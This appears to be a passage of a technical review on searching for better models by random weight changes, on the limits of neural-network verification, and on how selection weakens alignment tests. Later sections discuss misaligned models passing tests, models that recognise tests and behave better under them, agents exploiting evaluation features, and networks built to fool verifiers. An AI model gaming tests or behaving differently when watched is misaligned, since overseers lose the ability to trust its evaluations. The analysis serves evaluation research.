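On the two stronger models, voting over varied answers was enough to match weight noise. Selecting good copies helped the two weaker models, whose unselected answers were too often wrong. Weight noise scored 33.2% with the 1.5-billion-weight model, far below the 52.7% that *Neural Thickets* reports for the same task.

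Dufour and colleagues also tested individual noisy copies of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The best one gained 11 points on the examples used to select it but only 2.4 on new ones. On another set of new questions, a sample of the selected copies averaged 69.7%, compared with 69.4% for randomly chosen copies and 67.7% for the original.

Given these results, RandOpt's accuracy is weak evidence that there are many better models near a given model in weight space. The results are less relevant to solution density, which is measured by comparing single copies with the original, without voting. Dufour and colleagues accept that useful structure may still exist near the model.

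### From many guesses to one model

Methods that produce a single model test for that structure more directly, because voting cannot improve their results. *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Yang and Kasneci, 2026) tried five models on five tasks. The best single noisy copy improved on the original by less than two points on average.

They then combined 500 scored copies into one update. Their method averages the noise of the best copies, giving more weight to higher scores, then gives less weight to copies whose noise fits poorly with that average. It keeps the update only if the updated model does better on separate examples, and it may repeat the process from that model. The average gain was 8.1 points. On Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 10.8% to 42.3%, while the best single copy scored 10.7%.

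The individual scores therefore contain information about which directions in weight space are useful, even if few single guesses help much. An ES update relies on the same kind of information. Zhang and colleagues also split the best copies into two halves. In all 25 combinations of model and task, the two halves varied along more similar directions than chance would explain.

Another way to get a single good model is to choose the candidates more carefully. In *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) used Bayesian optimisation, which uses the scores so far to predict which candidates are promising. They limited the search to 64 random directions in weight space. In most settings, the best of 200 candidates chosen this way matched or beat the best of 1,000 random ones.

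This did not help where the neighbourhood seemed to contain no better model. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the search raised the smallest model's score on the selection examples from 37.0% to 44.6%, but its test accuracy fell from 30.7% to 28.6%.

### Why some behaviours are easier to find

In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (November 2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić offer an explanation for why useful changes exist near a model. They began with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common form of fine-tuning that uses gradients to train a small addition to each weight matrix. For each input, they measured how fine-tuning changed the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next. They split each change into the average change across all inputs and a remainder specific to that input.

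For example, suppose fine-tuning changes the hidden state by (3, 1) for one input and (3, −1) for another. The shared part is (3, 0). Its squared length is 9, and the average squared length of the full changes is 10, so the shared part accounts for 90% of the average squared length. Across 18 language models and 17 tasks, it accounted for 83%. Keeping only the shared part preserved 85% of the gain in accuracy. Removing it preserved 61%, so the shared part and the rest must overlap in what they do.

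The researchers then trained a "shift adapter", which learns one vector per layer and adds it to that layer's hidden state for every input. It averaged 74.6% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the original models. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, the shift adapter had about 40,000 trainable weights and LoRA had 9.2 million.

Gröger and colleagues conclude that pretraining supplies most abilities and that fine-tuning mainly pushes the model into a state where it uses them. They call this the potentiality principle. The principle applies only when the model already represents what the task needs. After training on 9 billion tokens of text, OLMo-2-7B could learn to write in only 7 or 8 of 42 non-Latin scripts from a constant shift, compared with 38 to 41 after 105 billion tokens. On a task whose answer depended on the number of vowels in a list of invented words, the shift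 adapter did little better than chance, while a large LoRA did clearly better on the two models the researchers tested it on.

On this view, a random weight change helps when it pushes the hidden states into the region that produces a behaviour, so wider regions should be easier to hit. To measure width, the researchers varied the length and direction of each learned shift and recorded the share of variations that kept at least half the original gain.

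They also repeated the random search on all 18 models. At each noise level, they scored 300 noisy copies on 32 examples and retested the best 20 on 64 new ones. A copy counted as an expert if it gained at least 10 percentage points on the new examples and still wrote fluently. On GSM8K, they found experts in 12 of the 18 models. On average, 20% of the retested copies were experts, but the share ranged from 87% in two models to 3% or less in ten. Larger models did not reliably have a larger share, since one with 27 billion weights had only 12%. Strong models may have less room for a ten-point gain.

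The researchers retested only the best 20 of the original 300 copies, so these shares are not solution densities. If four of those 20 are experts, the density among all 300 is at least 4/300, or 1.3%.

The search was much less successful on nine simple behaviours:

| Behaviour | Models with an expert, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Copying the input under a condition | 5 |
| Answering in bullet points | 4 |
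| Copying the input | 3 |
| Returning the last word of the input | 0 |
| Applying a letter cipher | 0 |
| Using an arbitrary lookup table | 0 |
| Answering in French | 0 |
| Answering like a pirate | 0 |
| Answering like a grumpy critic | 0 |

The last three behaviours had the narrowest regions. When the researchers divided all combinations of model and behaviour into four equal groups by region width, the search found an expert for none of the combinations in the narrowest group and 17% of those in the widest.

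This supports the explanation, but width may not be the only cause. The behaviours with wider regions were also the ones the trained shift produced most reliably, so they may have been easier in other ways. A constant shift also does not fully account for the GSM8K experts' improvement, since a shift adapter trained on their answers reproduced only 48% of it.

### Robustness, honesty and verified properties

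None of the papers discussed here measures how often a random change makes a model more adversarially robust, more honest or easier to verify. The closest result comes from Dufour and colleagues, who tested image classifiers on data that differed from their training data. They made copies of DINOv3, a vision network with 6.7 billion weights, added noise to each copy's weights, trained a new final layer for each and took a vote of the best ten.

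This raised accuracy in the worst-performing region by 1.0 point, from 35.1%, on satellite images, and in the worst-performing group by 0.3 points, from 78.9%, on Waterbirds, a set of bird images. Adding random numbers to the class scores raised these accuracies by 6.2 and 5.0 points, largely by correcting how often the classifier chose each class. Useful weight changes therefore seem to have been rare or small in this test, which did not involve adversarial attacks.

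Changes that make a model adversarially robust may be rarer than changes that improve its task score, because robustness depends on the worst allowed input. Small random changes to an ordinary image classifier probably leave its accuracy under a strong attack close to zero. Changes that make a model honest could be more common if the pretrained model already represents what it does and doesn't know. That may not be enough, though, because many pretrained models can write in French, yet random search never found a copy that did so by default.

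An experiment to measure these densities could work as follows:

1. Take models of several sizes from one family and draw 3,000 noisy copies of each at several noise levels.
2. Score every copy on the property and on ordinary tasks. For adversarial robustness, run a new attack on each copy. For a verified property, use small networks and give the same sound verifier the same time limit on each. For one part of honesty, measure self-knowledge with d′, as in the ESMA experiments.
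3. Retest the copies that appear to have improved, along with a random sample of the others, on new inputs. The sample shows how many useful changes the first test missed.
4. Repeat the test on the unchanged model with different inputs and random seeds, to find how often luck alone looks like an improvement.
5. Report the share of copies that improve by each of several margins without losing accuracy on ordinary tasks.

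If none of the 3,000 copies improved by the chosen margin, the density would probably be below one in 1,000.

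## Does passing the test mean the network has the property?

If a sound verifier proves a property, the network has that property as stated, no matter how many candidates the search tried. Passing a sampled or learned test is weaker evidence. How strong that evidence is depends on how common the property was among the candidates before testing, how often networks without it pass, and how the search used the test.

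### What a proof leaves open

Suppose one faulty network in a thousand passes a sampled test by luck. If a search tries a million faulty candidates, about a thousand will pass the test, but a sound verifier will not certify any of the million.

The stated property may still not be the one the engineer wanted. A classifier that answers "cat" to every image is robust, since no change to the input alters its answer. The property must also specify which inputs it covers. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) that in most cases nobody can define mathematically which inputs a network will receive in use. Engineers therefore usually prove robustness in small regions around the examples in a dataset, which leaves out any new photograph that falls outside them.

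People can also make mistakes when they write the property down. In the standard format that Cordeiro and colleagues describe, a one-line definition of robustness for a single image takes a couple of thousand lines. That format had no formal grammar, and different verifiers accepted slightly different variants of it. A new version released this year has a formal grammar, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

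Verifiers can have bugs. *SoundnessBench* (2024) trained networks with hidden counterexamples and used them to find bugs in three leading verifiers. It also reports that in the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou appeared to prove every property in one benchmark, but the result was unsound because of a problem with an external solver. A search that used a verifier with a bug as its score could exploit the bug, as other searches have exploited faulty fitness functions.

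### The gap between a proof and running software

Most verifiers model networks using exact real arithmetic, while deployed networks round after each operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 0 if the program adds first, because the format cannot store 16,777,217, and 1 if it subtracts first. Different hardware and software add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give different outputs on different machines.

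Rounding can break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that computes x/(|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic, its output never falls as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x.

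Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much floating-point execution affects proofs of robustness. On three ordinary image classifiers, a formally verified certifier issued false certificates, but Murray found them only for input changes of about two millionths or less. At the larger radii used in practice, an attack found no false certificate for any test image.

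Murray then altered the weights to amplify rounding errors. The altered MNIST classifier was 98.33% accurate, down from 98.40%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. On an altered CIFAR-10 classifier, at least 7.9% of the certificates were false.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave normally in one computing environment and misclassify almost everything in another. One was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit. Every verifier they tested failed to detect at least some of these networks.

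Both studies involved deliberate attacks. A search that rewards certificates is not designed as an attack, but its score does not penalize weights that amplify rounding errors. Neither study tested networks produced by such a search.

Murray's own certifier closes the gap by also bounding the rounding error over the whole region of allowed inputs. It takes milliseconds per image and certifies nearly as many images as before, except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment recover most of the lost certifications. Checking the program code directly is much less advanced. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 small neural-network programs, and on average the verifiers returned a correct verdict on 11% and a wrong one on 3%.

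The 2026 competition checks each counterexample by running the network in one fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues note that an input extremely close to the boundary could count as a counterexample in one environment and not in another.

### How much a pass is worth

Many properties of large language models have no verifier. Suppose a developer wants an aligned model, one that pursues the goals its developers intend, and the available training methods produce one 10% of the time. The developer has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

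An argument from a forum discussion of AI safety compares two ways of using this test. In the first, the developer keeps the test out of training, discards any model that fails, and trains a new one by another method. In the argument's example, 100 of 1,000 models are aligned, and 90 of these pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 also pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

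The second way adds a term to the training loss that penalizes failing the test. The argument assumes that any misaligned model that fails is very close in weight space to a misaligned model that passes. Gradient descent can then make a failing model pass with a tiny change to its weights that leaves it misaligned. Almost every model ends up passing, so the chance that a passing model is aligned probably stays near 10%.

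The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, while the 10% is a prediction about gradient descent that depends on the assumption. Both numbers also depend on the base rate. The next table covers only the first way, and where there are two tests, it assumes their errors are independent.

| Base rate of aligned models | Tests | Chance that a passing model is aligned | Models trained per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
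| 10% | 1 | 50% | 5.6 |
| 10% | 2 | 90% | 11 |
| 1% | 1 | 8% | 9.3 |
| 1% | 2 | 45% | 56 |

If 1% of trained models are aligned, a developer with two good tests has to train about 56 models on average to get one that passes both, and that model is still more likely to be misaligned than aligned. Few developers could afford this if each training run is expensive.

### Where evolution falls

Evolutionary search falls between drawing networks independently and training them on the test. Its first round can be a set of independent draws, but each later round starts from candidates that scored well earlier. The chance that a passing network has the property then depends on how easily the search can reach passing networks with and without it from the current parents.

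Suppose one mutation in 100 makes a failing network pass the test without giving it the property, and one in 10,000 makes it pass and gives it the property. Then the first mutated network to pass has the property only about 1% of the time. This can happen even if half of all independently trained networks that pass have the property.

The methods described earlier fall at different points between fresh draws and training on the test. RandOpt is close to fresh draws because it draws all its noisy copies around one fixed model, although it keeps the top scorers rather than every copy above a threshold. An evolution strategy is closer to training on the test because its average update follows the slope of the noisy copies' pass rate, so it moves toward whichever kind of passing network raises that rate fastest.

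A developer who adjusts a training method after each failed test is doing a similar search by hand. The number of results limits how far the search can adapt to the test. Ten pass/fail results can distinguish at most 1,024 cases, so they allow much less fitting to the test than thousands of scored candidates do.

### Two objections

One objection is that training methods may succeed or fail together, because the same community of researchers invents them and the same facts about neural networks determine whether they work. Suppose, as an extreme case, that there is a 10% chance that every method works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, it has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance is 10%, and if two fail before one passes, it is about 1%. A developer who keeps trying methods until a model passes gets an aligned model 10%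 of the time, the same as without the test.

Defenders of the argument accept that fresh draws help only when some methods work and others don't. Each failure is still evidence against the methods tried so far, so after several failures a developer would do better to look for new methods than to keep drawing from the old ones.

Critics also say that no sharp line divides training from validation. An ordinary training loss already rewards many things that tend to accompany alignment, and developers use validation results to decide what to train next. Training on a test may even produce more aligned models while making the test less informative. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a passing model is aligned are

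odds before testing × (share of aligned models that pass ÷ share of misaligned models that pass).

If training on the test raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% and made every model pass, a passing model would have a 60% chance of being aligned, compared with 50% from fresh draws. However, the developer could not use this test to tell whether the share had risen to 60% or stayed at 10%. This is a good reason to keep at least one very different test out of training. It is hard to know how different two tests are, though, since a misaligned model that passes one may also pass the other.

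### Experiments on repeated selection

Few studies directly measure how repeated selection makes a test less reliable. The closest measurements come from *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model rewrote its own instructions. In each round, the model proposed eight new versions and could adopt one. A version qualified if it raised accuracy by at least two percentage points on 1,500 mathematics problems and lowered it by no more than two on 1,500 general-knowledge questions.

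One quick rule is to adopt the first version of the instructions that beats the current one on three mathematics problems and does no worse on a small control sample. Three runs using this rule adopted 22 versions, 18 of which did not qualify. The final instructions scored 0.8 points lower than the original instructions on separate mathematics problems.

Somewhat larger samples did not solve this. When the researchers replayed the rule on recorded rounds, it adopted a version that did not qualify 57.8% of the time with three problems and 77.1% of the time with 30. The rate probably rose because ties block adoption and are rarer in larger samples. Most recorded rounds had no qualifying version, but each had eight candidates that could score well by chance. The figures also count adopting a version that improved by less than two points as a mistake.

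Selection on the full set of tasks worked much better. Six runs of eight rounds adopted seven new versions in total, and the final instructions gained an average of 4.9 points on 500 new mathematics problems. The large test therefore remained useful after a few selections, but these runs don't show whether it would after thousands.

Selection can also improve one property while harming another. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trained models on answers chosen by a reward model, a separate model that scores answer quality. Emergent misalignment, a broad tendency to misbehave that can follow training on a narrow kind of bad example, fell in 15 of 20 runs, though only by half a point on average. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, fell in only 10% of runs and usually rose, which a test for emergent misalignment alone would have missed.

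Anthropic had AI agents search for better alignment methods and found that the agents tended to exploit features of the models and datasets they were given. In a further trial, one of the agents' methods produced no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic suggests letting the agents test their ideas on several datasets during the search.

A more direct experiment would be to plant a known fault in many networks, select those that pass one detector over more and more rounds, and count how many of the passing networks still have the fault. Detectors not used for selection could show whether the fault was gone or only harder to detect. SHARPEN's backdoor tests could not show this because they used the same known trigger for both repair and measurement.

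### Lucky winners

Picking the network with the highest score tends to overstate its pass rate, even when no candidate exploits the test. Suppose 100 networks all have a true pass rate of 80%, and each takes 100 tests. The highest scorer will get about 89% on average, by luck. With 1,000 tests each, the highest score will average about 83%. The best noisy copy in Dufour and colleagues' experiment showed the same effect, losing most of its gain on new examples.

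The simplest remedy is to retest the winner on new examples. But *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) shows that reusing the old examples is safe when a developer picks the best of several models, trains an updated version of it, and wants to know whether the update is better. Luck has probably inflated the original model's score on the old examples, and the update has to beat that score, so the developer is less likely to accept a bad update.

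The method uses only examples that exactly one of the two models gets right. If the update is no better, it should get at most about half of these right. It would get at least 12 of 15 right by luck no more than 1.8% of the time, so a developer who tolerates a 5% error rate could accept the update after that result. It would get at least 10 of 15 right by luck up to 15% of the time, which is too often.

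Reusing old examples also saves computation, because the developer already has the original model's answers to them. With 256 new evaluations, the developer can compare the models on 256 old examples but only 128 new ones, since both models must be run on each new example. The guarantee requires the developer to fix the method for training the update without using the old examples. Chen and Li give a case where the guarantee fails because the update was chosen using them. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an evolutionary search that compares many offspring on the same tests.

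### What a clean record shows

If a network fails none of n independent tests, its failure rate is probably below about 3/n. A network with a higher failure rate would fail at least one of the n tests more than 95% of the time. After 1,000 tests without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%, but not that it is zero.

The 3/n rule assumes that the engineer chose the network before seeing the results. Suppose a search gives 300 tests to each of 1,000 networks, all with a true failure rate of 1%. About 49 will pass every test by luck. For a bound that holds for all 1,000 networks at once, the 3 in the formula has to rise to 9.9, so passing 300 tests shows only that a network's failure rate is below 3.3%. Alternatively, the engineer can pick one network and give it new tests. The 3/n rule then applies to the new results.

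The tests must also resemble the conditions in which people will use the network. An attacker looks for inputs that cause failures, so results from random tests don't establish an upper limit on how often attacks succeed. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies statistical limits on what AI agents can achieve in a given number of attempts, warns against treating such limits as unconditional safety claims. The limits depend on assumptions that the audits don't test, and can change substantially if those assumptions change.

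### Looking at results more than once

Most statistical tests assume that the results are checked once, after a number of trials fixed in advance. People running a search often check as they go and stop when the answer looks clear, which gives them more chances to be misled by luck. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally good models and checked their ranking 200 times. Methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs.

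Anytime-valid methods keep their error rate no matter how often the tester checks the results or when the tester stops. In one such method, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that network A is better than network B. On each example that exactly one network gets right, the gambler stakes a quarter of the money on A. A win multiplies the money by 1.25, and a loss multiplies it by 0.75. If A is no better, the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The tester can stop and declare A better as soon as the money reaches 20 units.

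After 24 such examples, the gambler needs 20 wins to have more than 20 units. A single test planned in advance for 24 examples would need only 17. The gambler needs three more wins because the results can be checked at any time.

Another approach divides the permitted error among all the looks. The formula in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives the nth look a share proportional to 1/n², so the total stays within the limit however many looks there are. With 1,000 results and 95% confidence, the margin of error is 9.5 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for a single planned look using the same kind of bound.

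Wang and colleagues combine both ideas. Their method uses a betting test to decide whether each candidate beats the current version. It splits a 5% error budget so that later rounds get less, with 3 percentage points for the first round and about 0.05 for the eighth. In 384 replays of recorded rounds, it made no wrong decisions and needed 19.4% of the scores on average.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) applies a similar budget to AI agents that edit their own instructions and tools. Sengupta leaves open whether the guarantee still holds when the agent proposes its own edits, since the agent might learn to exploit whatever error the test allows. The main experiments left out this check on edits because it took too long to run.

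These methods do not correct for a search that adapts to the test examples. Wang and colleagues' guarantee covers only the tasks they used to score the candidates. A candidate that had memorised those tasks would receive a valid certificate for them but could still fail on new ones. Detecting this requires examples that were not used in the search.

### Models that recognise a test

A behavioural test is less informative if a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves better when it is. Suppose half of all misaligned models do this and always pass. With the earlier test, the share of misaligned models that pass then rises from 10% to 55%. If 10% of models are aligned, the chance that a passing model is aligned falls from 50% to 15%.

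A second test of the same kind doesn't help, because models that recognise the first will probably recognise the second. If they do, a model that passes both still has only a 15% chance of being aligned. A long record of passed tests has the same weakness, because the 3/n rule would then apply only to situations that the model classifies as tests.

Selection could make this worse. A search that rewards good behaviour under test favours both models that behave well everywhere and models that behave well only under test, since both can score equally well. Szász and colleagues built networks that pass in one environment and fail in another without reasoning about tests. Tests that closely resemble ordinary use give a model fewer clues that it is being tested, and checks during use can catch some of the failures that tests miss.
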